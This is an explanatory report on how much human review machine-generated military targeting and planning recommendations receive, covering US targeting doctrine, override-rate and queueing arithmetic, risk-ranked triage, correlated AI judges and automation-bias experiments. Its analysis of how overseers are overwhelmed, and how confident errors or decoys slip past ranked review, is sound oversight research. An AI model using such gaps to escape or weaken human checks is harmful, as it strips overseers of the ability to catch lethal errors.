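# Rubber-Stamping of Machine-Generated Military Recommendations: How Much Human Review Do They Receive?

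## How machine recommendations reach a human approver, and what counts as a real review

A decision-support system is software that produces or ranks recommendations, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Older systems follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions a program that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. Military staffs use them to pick out vehicles in drone video and to rank people or buildings as possible targets, and some are trying them for drafting plans.

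None of this software fires a weapon by itself. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which picks and attacks a target without further human input. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter may attack at once, but the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Much therefore depends on the approval step, the point in a staff process where a named person must agree before a recommendation goes forward. Rubber-stamping means giving that formal approval without a check that could have changed the outcome.

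How common rubber-stamping is and whether it gets worse as recommendations arrive faster are empirical questions. Interpreting the evidence requires knowing where in the process people look at a recommendation and what they would have to do for that to count as a real review.

### One target, from raw intelligence to a strike

Countries choose targets differently and keep much of the process secret. The US has published its procedure in some detail, so it makes the best example. Suppose intercepted calls and satellite images suggest that an enemy headquarters occupies a building. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, the process starts with a target nomination, a proposal to add a person, building or object to a list for possible attack. Analysts open an electronic folder and build the target package, a file with the building's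 location, the evidence of its military use, the expected civilian harm and the proposed weapon. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the building goes on a list of candidates.

Intelligence agencies outside the command can check for themselves whether a building really is a headquarters, a step the manual calls vetting. Vetting is optional, and its findings do not bind the commander. The commander requests it when the risk of misidentifying the target is high or when civilians may also use the site, and the manual advises against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. Every candidate must, however, pass validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot). A board can in principle do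 this from the folder alone. In 2018, before today's targeting software came into wide use, US planners were therefore already rationing the check most likely to bring in an independent reviewer.

Trained and certified staff then make a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the attack is likely to cause. The manual does not allow commanders to base the decision on this estimate alone, and if the concern passes a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

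The text an approver reads at this point can be very short. Slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW, 2018) show a sample entry for a headquarters, with a target number, a type of bomb, two kinds of intelligence source, a sentence on the purpose of the strike and the restriction "night time attack only". The damage estimate reads "D:250, N:12", which presumably means 250 expected casualties by day and 12 by night. If so, the case for striking depends on the figure of 12, which a reader cannot check from the entry.

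A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision. Nominations for a given period go into one draft list in order of priority, which the commander approves, rejects or changes. By then the staff has reduced each folder to a brief and the whole plan to a presentation, so the commander tends to see less of the evidence than the staff did.

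Just before weapons release, operations staff and crews make a final check. They confirm that the target is at the location listed in the target folder and that striking it still serves the plan, and they identify what they are about to attack. This is the last chance to notice that the target has changed, for example because a headquarters moved out a month ago.

Software does more in some of these steps than in others. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this work, computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone images and draw a yellow box around them, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system then ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike, and lets the user compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike and send the order from the same screen. Analysts are still responsible for validating the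 labels. Much of the time saved had gone to clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the program, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In principle, staff could use the saved time for checking, but they could also use it to work on more targets.

Blanchard and Bruun describe target-nomination software that flags people whose behavior resembles that of known suspects, as Israel's Lavender reportedly already does. They treat software for estimating collateral damage more as something commentators have suggested. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue for distinguishing systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. Both can make the same mistake, but a nomination system presents it as a proposal to kill someone, and the way the proposal appears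 on screen can predispose the reader to agree.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an invented example of where this may be heading. Software combines intercepts, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, using only aircraft already on station. The new option has a bomb with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. The commander and the lawyer sensibly weigh the extra civilian risk against the chance of escape. But the same system produced the identification, the estimate and the list of alternatives, so if it has misread the building, nothing they are shown will reveal the mistake.

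Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir, the company behind Maven's software, that parts of the software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system completes the remaining links from sensor to weapon. A single tap on a screen could then easily serve as both the approval and the last check before the weapon is released.

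### Plans, aircraft and ammunition

A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a mission. For an air strike, it sets out which aircraft attack which targets with which weapons. A staff drafts a few, compares them and recommends one to the commander, who chooses. In an Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense (2025) reported, people took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all ten would have worked. Somebody still has to find out which ones would work, and writing them faster does not make them faster to read. Reading them also cannot reveal a good option that the software never listed.

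In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the US air tasking cycle, which runs for 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flights. The target list closes 36 hours before the flights begin. Between 48 and 18 hours before the flights, planners match targets to weapons, then assign aircraft, crews and refueling tankers to missions. They turn the plan into formal orders over the next six hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the kind of scheduling software parcel companies use could produce the allocation in minutes. With human review and revision, it might take a few hours, compared with the 12 to 18 hours it seems to take now. They would leave the choice of weapons and the tactical planning to experienced people.

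Their other case is artillery ammunition. Units report what they hold and expect to need, planners check the reports (which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate), someone writes the order, and someone else plans the deliveries. Software could keep a draft order constantly up to date for a commander to approve. Nobody had built either system in the form they propose.

Automation would remove some errors. Different headquarters may now work from different versions of the same spreadsheet, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a staff with an old copy could strike a site that has since been added to the protected list. They also worry that officers who learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they receive will stop once they believe the system has already cross-checked everything.

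### Targets prepared for months and targets found this morning

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which deals with planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up or become urgent during the current day's operations. Regional commands keep databases and folders for their contingency plans, so work on a planned target can begin long before any fighting. This leaves time for outside vetting, a second opinion, or another satellite pass, but an old folder may be out of date.

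When a target is found on the day of the strike, the staff must locate it, track it, decide whether to attack, strike and assess the result, sometimes within minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of diligence as for targets planned in advance, but accept that the staff may know the target in less detail before the strike. An aircraft that carries both the sensor and the weapon can go from detection to attack with what the manual calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

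Almost any claim about human review is hard to judge without knowing how much work came before the final approval. Thirty seconds from a commander may be enough after analysts, a lawyer and an outside agency have spent three months on a target. If software flagged a truck ten minutes ago, those thirty seconds may be most of the review it gets.

### Four conditions for a substantive review

Several papers on human oversight of AI list what an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) has an influential list, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates more plainly: the person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognize a risk, be in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for instance), and want to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the ability to act into authority, skill, willingness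 and a correct understanding of the situation, and adds the effort an intervention takes, including time.

A review is substantive when the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to find errors in a recommendation and block it. An outsider might be able to observe these four conditions in a military approval.

- **Time.** Enough minutes to open the evidence behind the recommendation, given everything else in the queue.
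- **Information independent of the machine.** Something the software did not produce or select, such as the raw video or a report from a different source. A reviewer who compares the software's target with the software's own summary is checking for typing errors.
- **Skill.** The ability to tell a rocket launcher from a water tanker in a grainy image, or to see that a damage estimate assumes an empty building.
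- **Authority to refuse.** The power to stop the item, and to use that power without being punished for slowing things down.

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. An expert who has an hour but no independent source can only judge whether the recommendation is internally consistent, and a wrong recommendation may be very consistent. The list leaves out the reviewer's motivation because records rarely show it.

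Requiring every approver to meet all four conditions seems too strict. A commander who signs a list of eighty targets cannot study eighty folders, and has a staff to do that work. It is enough for one person with the power to stop an item to have met the conditions for that item. In a long chain of approvals, however, each person may assume that someone else did the proper review, so a target with five signatures may have had no substantive review.

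### Four measures, and how each one misleads

Review time per item is how many seconds or minutes one person spends on one recommendation at one approval step. It is most useful as an upper limit on how much checking that person could have done. For example, nobody can compare three intelligence sources in ten seconds. A ten-minute review is only weak evidence of careful checking, since the file may have sat open while the reviewer answered the phone. The measure also leaves out whatever happened at other approval steps.

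The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, and the approval rate is the share they accept unchanged. A 99 percent approval rate doesn't prove negligence, though people often cite it as if it did, because careful and careless reviewers can both produce it. Suppose an excellent system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers find and reject all 10. They approve 990, none of them wrong. Now suppose a poor system makes 1,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 10 at random without looking at any. On average, 2 of those 10 will be wrong, so the reviewers will approve 990 recommendations, 198 of them wrong.

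A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong one, and *f* the chance that a reviewer overrides a right one. Then

$$\text{override rate} = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

which is one observed number with three unknowns behind it. Review is worth something only to the extent that *d* is larger than *f*. When the two are equal, overrides have nothing to do with errors, and that is rubber-stamping even if the override rate is respectable.

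Air Force figures show how much *e* can vary. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that, in the experiment with the eight-second plans, one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a possible fix. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool in a follow-up produced valid recommendations 97 percent of the time. An override rate of 3 percent would be about right for the 97 percent tool, but for the 70 percent tool it would mean that at least nine in ten bad plans got through.

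Seeded errors get at *d* directly. A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place among the recommendations to see whether reviewers find it. Testers need to count wrongly rejected good items too, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every seed. With both numbers in hand, the formula can be turned around to estimate how often the machine is wrong:

$$e = \frac{\text{override rate} - f}{d - f}$$

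This holds only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones, but testers tend to plant mistakes they can think of. Reviewers who know a test is under way may also look harder than usual. The samples are often small, too. A reviewer who catches 9 out of 10 planted mistakes could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. Planting a false target in live operations is riskier, because someone must be certain to remove it before anyone attacks it.

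The remaining evidence is errors discovered afterwards. These are real errors, but only the ones somebody looked for. Assessment after a US strike deals largely with whether the weapon had its intended effect, so it may not reveal that the weapon destroyed the wrong building. Good targets that reviewers wrongly rejected may never be discovered. A low count of discovered errors can therefore mean careful reviewers, an accurate machine or a lack of investigators. Even a proven error doesn't establish whether the reviewer could have caught it with the information available at the time.

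### Three reasons to approve without checking

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. This can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when an officer approves an apartment block as a target because the software labeled it a command post. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no warning, as when the officer overlooks a clinic next door because no alert came up. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that is right.

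Rubber-stamping can result from automation bias, in which the reviewer trusts the software too much, but it can also result from a workload that leaves no time for review. An officer who distrusts the software may still have only ninety seconds for each item. A third possible cause is an instruction to accept the output, whether a written order or a superior's well-understood wish. In that case, the reviewer may have doubts and enough time to check the output, but lack the authority to act on those doubts.

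Such an instruction is not necessarily reckless. In the follow-up experiment, the U.S. Air Force rated 97 percent of the best software's recommendations as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human staff's plans. A commander could conclude from those numbers that second-guessing the machine would do more harm than good. Whether that is right depends on whether the software would be as accurate in a war in which the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors, and on how serious the errors in the remaining 3 percent are. The percentage doesn't reflect severity, since a plan that runs a tanker short of fuel and a plan that bombs a school each count as one invalid recommendation.

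The causes of rubber-stamping reinforce each other but need different remedies. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect over-trust to be worst where the pace is fast, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list automation bias separately from the pressure on leaders to cut the time and people in a decision once the software looks capable. Training and better screens might reduce over-trust, but they would not help an officer who has only ninety seconds per item. That officer needs colleagues or a shorter queue, and none of these measures helps someone under orders to approve.

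Over-trust, workload and instructions to approve can all produce the same record of short reviews and few overrides. Telling them apart requires comparing reviews done under different conditions. If reviewers with plenty of time still miss errors that they catch when working without the machine's advice, over-trust is the likely cause. If they catch more errors as the queue shrinks, workload was the cause. An instruction should show up in the orders themselves, in what happened to people who refused, or in an override rate that drops on the day a new policy takes effect.

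## How volume and staffing set the time available for each decision

Suppose *k* reviewers staff one approval step, *N* recommendations reach them every hour, and each recommendation goes to one reviewer. The team has 60*k* minutes of attention to spend in that hour, so the average review time per item can be at most

$$t_{\max} = \frac{60k}{N}\ \text{minutes.}$$

Six reviewers who receive 120 items an hour have 3 minutes for each. If new software raises the flow to 600 items an hour and the team stays the same size, they have 36 seconds for each. These numbers, like the others in the worked example that follows, are illustrative and are not estimates of the rates in US exercises, Gaza or Iran.

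Even without interruptions, real reviewers would have less time than this because work arrives unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI output as a queue. Its utilization, *u*, is the work that arrives per hour divided by the work the team can do per hour. At 100 percent or more, waiting times grow without limit. Below that, everything else equal, the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), which is 4 at 80 percent utilization and 19 at 95 percent. A team that spends the full 3 minutes on every item is at 100 percent. To stay at 80 percent, the six reviewers would have to average 2.4 minutes per item, or 29 seconds at the higher flow.

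### What more volume does to errors

If a substantive review takes 12 minutes, each reviewer can complete five an hour and the team can complete 30. The team can therefore review 25 percent of items when 120 arrive an hour and 5 percent when 600 do. Reviewing every item would take 24 reviewers at the lower rate and 120 at the higher one.

Now let 5 percent of items be wrong, let a full check catch 90 percent of errors, and let the team choose its 30 items at random and approve the rest unread. Those 30 items contain 1.5 errors on average, of which the team catches 1.35. At 120 items an hour there are 6 errors, so 4.65 get through. At 600 there are 30, and 28.65 get through. The number caught stays the same because it depends on the team's capacity, not on how much arrives. With *C* for that capacity, and *e* and *d* as in the override-rate formula (here 5 and 90 percent),

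$$\text{errors passed} = e\,(N - C\,d) \quad \text{when } N \ge C.$$

Once volume exceeds reviewers' capacity, every additional 100 items add five errors to the approved items. If reviewers never reject a good item, the override rate falls from 1.1 to 0.2 percent as volume grows, even though they work as carefully as before.

The team could instead spread its time evenly across all items. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with review time, so early minutes catch more than later ones. If a 12-minute review catches 90 percent of errors, a 3-minute review catches about 44 percent and a 36-second review about 11 percent. The team would then catch 2.6 errors an hour at the lower flow and 3.3 at the higher one, more than it would by fully checking a random few. But it could never catch more than about 3.5 an hour, however many items arrived, and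 at 600 items almost 27 errors an hour would still get through. The model also overstates what very short reviews catch. If it takes a minute to open the folder and find the image, a 36-second review catches nothing.

There is some evidence from patent offices that reviewers approve more when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used more than a million US applications to follow examiners whose time allowance shrank with each promotion. As the allowance fell by roughly half, grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions, and the extra patents seem to have been below average in quality. An examiner has to give reasons for refusing a patent but not for granting one, so running out of time favors approval. A person approving military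 targets would be in the same position if rejecting a recommendation required a written explanation and accepting it took one click.

A small radiology study found no link between reporting speed and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* gives an average reporting time of 25.8 minutes for CT scans with discrepancies in the report and 25.0 minutes for comparison scans. However, the study compared ordinary working speeds, so it cannot show what would happen if the same radiologists had a fifth of the time.

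### Checking the riskiest items first

An experienced reviewer would not choose items at random. Bartolucci and Vivo work out which drafts a rational reviewer would open, given a first impression of how likely each one is to be wrong. The reviewer should check a draft only if that likelihood exceeds

$$\pi^{*} = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K},$$

where *θ* is the cost of using reviewer time while other work waits, *κ* is how quickly review removes errors, and *K* is the harm done by an error that gets through. A longer queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer leaves more drafts unread and spends less time on the others. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 percent. The reviewer would now pass a draft with a 30 percent chance of being wrong without looking at it. This requires no over-trust in the machine. In targeting,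 *K* ought to be enormous, which would push the threshold down, but delay is also costly when a target may move. A staff that counts escaped targets more carefully than dead civilians will set the threshold too high.

The benefit of ranking depends on how well it picks out the errors. In the worked example, a ranking that finds errors at twice the random rate raises the number caught from 1.35 to 2.7 an hour.

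| How the team picks its 30 items (illustrative) | Errors passed per hour at 120 items | Errors passed per hour at 600 items |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.65 | 28.65 |
| Ranking twice as good as random | 3.30 | 27.30 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Ranking that puts every error outside the top 30 | 6.00 | 30.00 |

A perfect ranking would let reviewers catch as many errors as a full check, but real rankings are far from perfect. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that reviewing the least certain half of a language model's answers to a set of financial questions would catch 83 percent of its errors, but few overloaded teams can review half. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three small language models on questions about company accounts and ranked the answers by each model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. Reviewing the lowest-ranked tenth would have caught 18 to 22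 percent of the errors, and reviewing the lowest-ranked fifth, 32 to 37 percent.

Ranking does not reliably catch wrong answers that the machine gives with high confidence. Wang counted an answer as confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. Between 5 and 19 percent of all answers were confident and wrong, and reviewing the lowest-ranked fifth caught only 7 to 23 percent of those. Reviewing a random fifth would have caught about 20 percent, so for the worst of the three models, the ranking did worse than chance. A good decoy could cause the same problem for software that recognizes vehicles, because the more it looks like a rocket launcher, the higher its confidence score and the later it would be checked.

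Wang did better with detectors that read the model's internal activity, which caught 26 to 40 percent of the confident errors. But a detector trained on one set of financial questions worked less well on another, so it might also work less well when an enemy changes tactics. A simpler precaution is to check some items at random. If the six reviewers spent 24 of their 30 checks on the top of the list and 6 on items drawn at random from the rest, they would catch about 2.4 errors an hour instead of 2.7, but they might discover if the ranking had stopped working.

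Ranking has worked well in breast screening. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the results for 105,915 women: 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, and 44.2 percent less reading work. False positives did not rise significantly. Still, at least one radiologist read every scan, and the developers trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 scans. A military staff that approved low-risk targets unread would have no human check on those targets, and in a new kind of war its software would not have comparable data behind it.

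### When a second approval adds little

Suppose one reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and a second, equally good reviewer then checks whatever the first approved. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 80 percent of the remaining 20 percent, and together they catch 96 percent. If the second accepts everything the first accepted, together they still catch only 80 percent.

Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have a formula for the cases in between. If a reviewer working alone misses a share *m* of errors, and *a* is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, the chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed is

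$$a + (1-a)\,m.$$

Yang and Park (2026) explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the standard method sets *a* at 5 percent for low dependence, 14.3 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. Two reviewers who each catch 80 percent of errors would then together catch 95.2, 93.7 and 88 percent, respectively. The handbook that introduced these weights gave no documented basis for them. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, range from 20 to 100 percent. But each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both steps, and each student performed both steps alone, so the numbers may not apply to two officers.

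Hospitals have better evidence on two-person checks. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those got an independent one. For 92.5 percent of the doses that required a double-check, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The compulsory double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each and had no significant association with fewer errors. When nurses double-checked by choice, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower, perhaps because they did so when something looked odd. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. For a military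 target, that would mean watching the raw video before reading the analyst's assessment.

A second check can still help when the second person relies partly on the first, provided they also look at the material themselves. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search noisy images for a rare letter, in a task modeled on breast screening. Second inspectors saw marks supposedly left by a reliable partner and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. The marks stopped appearing in the last part of the experiment, but first and second inspectors together still found about 6 of the 9 targets in that part, compared with about 3 for people working alone.

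But those teams spent about twice as much time inspecting as one person. If the six reviewers in the example had to give every item two full checks, they could cover only 15 items an hour. Even if the two checks were perfectly independent, the reviewers would catch 0.74 errors an hour, fewer than the 1.35 they would catch by checking 30 items once.

A second machine would not use up their time, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If *n* machines have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes contain about as much evidence as

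$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts nine AI models that judged text at 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5, and using different model families or styles of prompt did not remove the shared errors. Unanimous machines are therefore much weaker evidence than they look.

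### Objections to the arithmetic

Analysts may have done much of the checking before items reach the final reviewers. If they have removed 80 percent of the errors, 600 items contain 6 errors instead of 30. But the analysts' time per item depends on their own *k* and *N*, so it also shrinks when nominations rise fivefold and the number of analysts doesn't. Folders finished before a war are an exception, but a stock of 3,000 would last only five hours at 600 an hour.

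Software can also make a full check shorter. Suppose it takes over finding files, which uses 9 of the 12 minutes. The six reviewers can then fully check 120 items an hour. At the lower flow they check everything and 0.6 errors an hour get through, a large improvement, but at 600 items an hour, 24.6 still get through. Software may also find things people wouldn't have had time to look for. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that scans unstructured data for signs of civilians, a search that is hard to do manually at the speed of the targeting cycle. In the remaining 3 minutes, reviewers must still look at something the software didn't select.

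AI can also make waits longer even when it reduces the average work per item. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, it cuts the average human work on a task from 60 minutes to 51, including later repairs. Yet waits get longer unless the team was already busy more than about 76 percent of the time, because a few missed errors come back as very long repair jobs. This example fits ammunition orders and flight schedules better than strikes, since nobody can repair a strike on the wrong building.

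Aircraft and munitions limit how many targets a force can attack, however many the software nominates. If the force can carry out only 40 strikes an hour, and final review covers only those 40, the six reviewers can split them and spend 9 minutes on each. But the 600 nominations must first be cut to 40, and if software does this by confidence score, convincing decoys will be among those left. Extra review time also can't restore alternatives that the software filtered out before the commander saw them, a failure that War on the Rocks (2026) warns of in targeting.

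A headquarters could also deliberately limit how many items reach its reviewers. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) calculates how fast tasks should reach an operator to achieve the desired accuracy. For the six reviewers to check every item fully, the limit would be 30 items an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and that the remedy is to restrict what comes in. It is mainly about fields such as scientific publishing, where anyone can submit. A headquarters that runs its own software could restrict the flow more easily, but its commander may not want to if the enemy seems to be moving faster.

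A more accurate machine may do more good than any of this. If the error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, 600 items an hour contain 6 errors, and the team, choosing items to check at random, catches 0.27 of them. The number that get through falls from 28.65 to 5.73, and almost none of that improvement comes from review. This is still more than the 4.65 that got through at 120 items an hour with the worse machine. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent to bring the number below 4.65. Whether the hourly total or the rate per item matters more depends on what the additional approvals replace. They reduce mistakes overall if they replace strikes that people would have chosen less accurately, but increase them if they are extra strikes.

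Someone also has to notice if the machine becomes less accurate, and random full checks are better at revealing this than at stopping individual errors. Over an eight-hour shift, 30 checks an hour would find about 2 errors if 1 percent of items were wrong and about 11 if the rate had climbed back to 5 percent. An alert staff would probably see the difference by the end of the shift, but at 600 items an hour it would already have approved about 230 wrong ones.

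## Laboratory experiments on how people check automated advice

The example of the six reviewers was based on the assumption that someone with 12 minutes for a recommendation would spend that time checking it. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1990s. They give people a computer aid that is usually right, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how often they notice the errors.

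### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told those students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

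The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41 percent. Students without it, who had to watch the instruments for every event, missed 0.18, or 3 percent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, or 65 percent, even though the gauge or map that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

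Students who had the aid were supposed to catch its failures, but they were much worse at this than students who had never used it. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid, so a manager who looked only at the totals would reasonably install it.

The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced about 81 percent of events when it had announced 94 percent. People can rely too much on a machine without overestimating it, so asking officers whether they trust their software may reveal little about whether they check it.

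### Whether training and expertise help

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and both individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

One of Skitka's results suggests that training can at least reduce it. In a follow-up to the cockpit experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify the instructions, but received an explanation of omission and commission errors and of people's tendency to rely too much on such aids. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every instruction.

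Crews told they could verify instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Crews ordered to verify followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Crews taught about the bias followed 2.59. Teaching crews about the bias therefore cut commission errors by about a third, but these crews still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. It had no effect on omission errors. Neither the word "Verify" nor the presence of a second person affected either kind of error.

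Ordering participants to check everything had little effect in this experiment, even though they only had to glance at another part of the screen to do so. Such an order is probably the easiest safeguard for a headquarters to adopt.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that people use the advice as a shortcut. Checking the gauges takes effort and the aid is usually right, so they follow its instruction without looking further. Skitka tested this by removing the need to search. Seventy students read that an aircraft's computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and they learned how reliable each source was. Over 18 such choices, they showed no overall preference for the computer and generally chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people who follow bad instructions in the simulator have mostly not looked at the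 other evidence.

That conclusion may be too generous. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors partly to failing to take in other information and partly to believing that the aid had better judgment. A written scenario also lays out the conflict far more clearly than a screen full of instruments does. Putting the raw video next to the software's label on a military staff's screens should help reviewers who would otherwise not look at the video, but those who look and discount what they see could still approve a water tanker as a rocket launcher.

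Another explanation is that automation frees people to attend to something else. The cockpit students also had to track a target with a joystick, and anyone who relied on the aid could stop watching the gauges. If that was their reason, they gained little from it, since students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than the others and found the work just as difficult.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also doubted that divided attention fully explains automation bias. They reviewed 40 studies and found the bias even when people had only one task, typically when they were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a display, and when the advice was hard to verify. Researchers had generally held that it occurs only when people are doing several things at once. Someone can verify a warning about one gauge with one look, but to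 verify a diagnosis they may have to find several facts, remember them and work out whether together they support it. Verifying a claim that a building is a headquarters is much more like verifying a diagnosis.

The evidence on whether harder tasks make people more likely to follow wrong automated advice is not entirely consistent. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a test of software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants acted on wrong alerts between 52 and 66 percent of the time, depending on the condition, but interruptions and more complex cases did not make them more likely to do so. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. People with such software also open the relevant drug references less often than people without it, and those who spend less time reading them make more errors. This fits the idea that people use the alerts as a shortcut better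 than the idea that they are mentally overloaded.

People may also feel that the machine shares the responsibility. In the first cockpit experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered the question afterwards, so some may have been explaining what they had done. Skitka also cites an older experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. Co-pilots in the cockpit also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which may have limited how much they could help. Staff officers reviewing a target usually have other work too.

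Finally, people stop expecting errors that rarely occur. Lyell and Coiera's review covers evidence that people miss more of a machine's errors when it has been consistently accurate. In the override-rate formula, *d* (the chance that a reviewer overrides wrong advice) may therefore fall as *e* (the machine's error rate) falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors, so 2 errors per 100 items get through. The machine then improves until it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Reviewers now seldom find errors and catch only 20 percent of them, so 0.8 errors per 100 items get through. But if an enemy learns to fool the sensors and the error rate returns to 5 percent while reviewers still catch only 20 percent, 4 errors per 100 items will get through, twice as many as at the start.

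### Pathologists and the pull of a number

In most of these experiments, participants chose whether to follow or ignore an instruction. Much military advice, however, is a number, such as a confidence score or an expected count of civilian casualties. Seeing a number can shift people's own estimates towards it, even if they do not accept it outright and even when it is wrong or irrelevant. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

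In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues studied both effects in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

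Rosbach and colleagues treated each final estimate as a weighted average,

$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A,$$

where *I* is the expert's earlier independent estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate, *F* is the final one and *w* is the weight on the AI. If an expert first said 20 percent, the AI said 40 and the expert then said 30, *w* would be 0.5. When they fitted a similar model to all the answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had 0.55. The experts were giving the machine almost as much influence as themselves.

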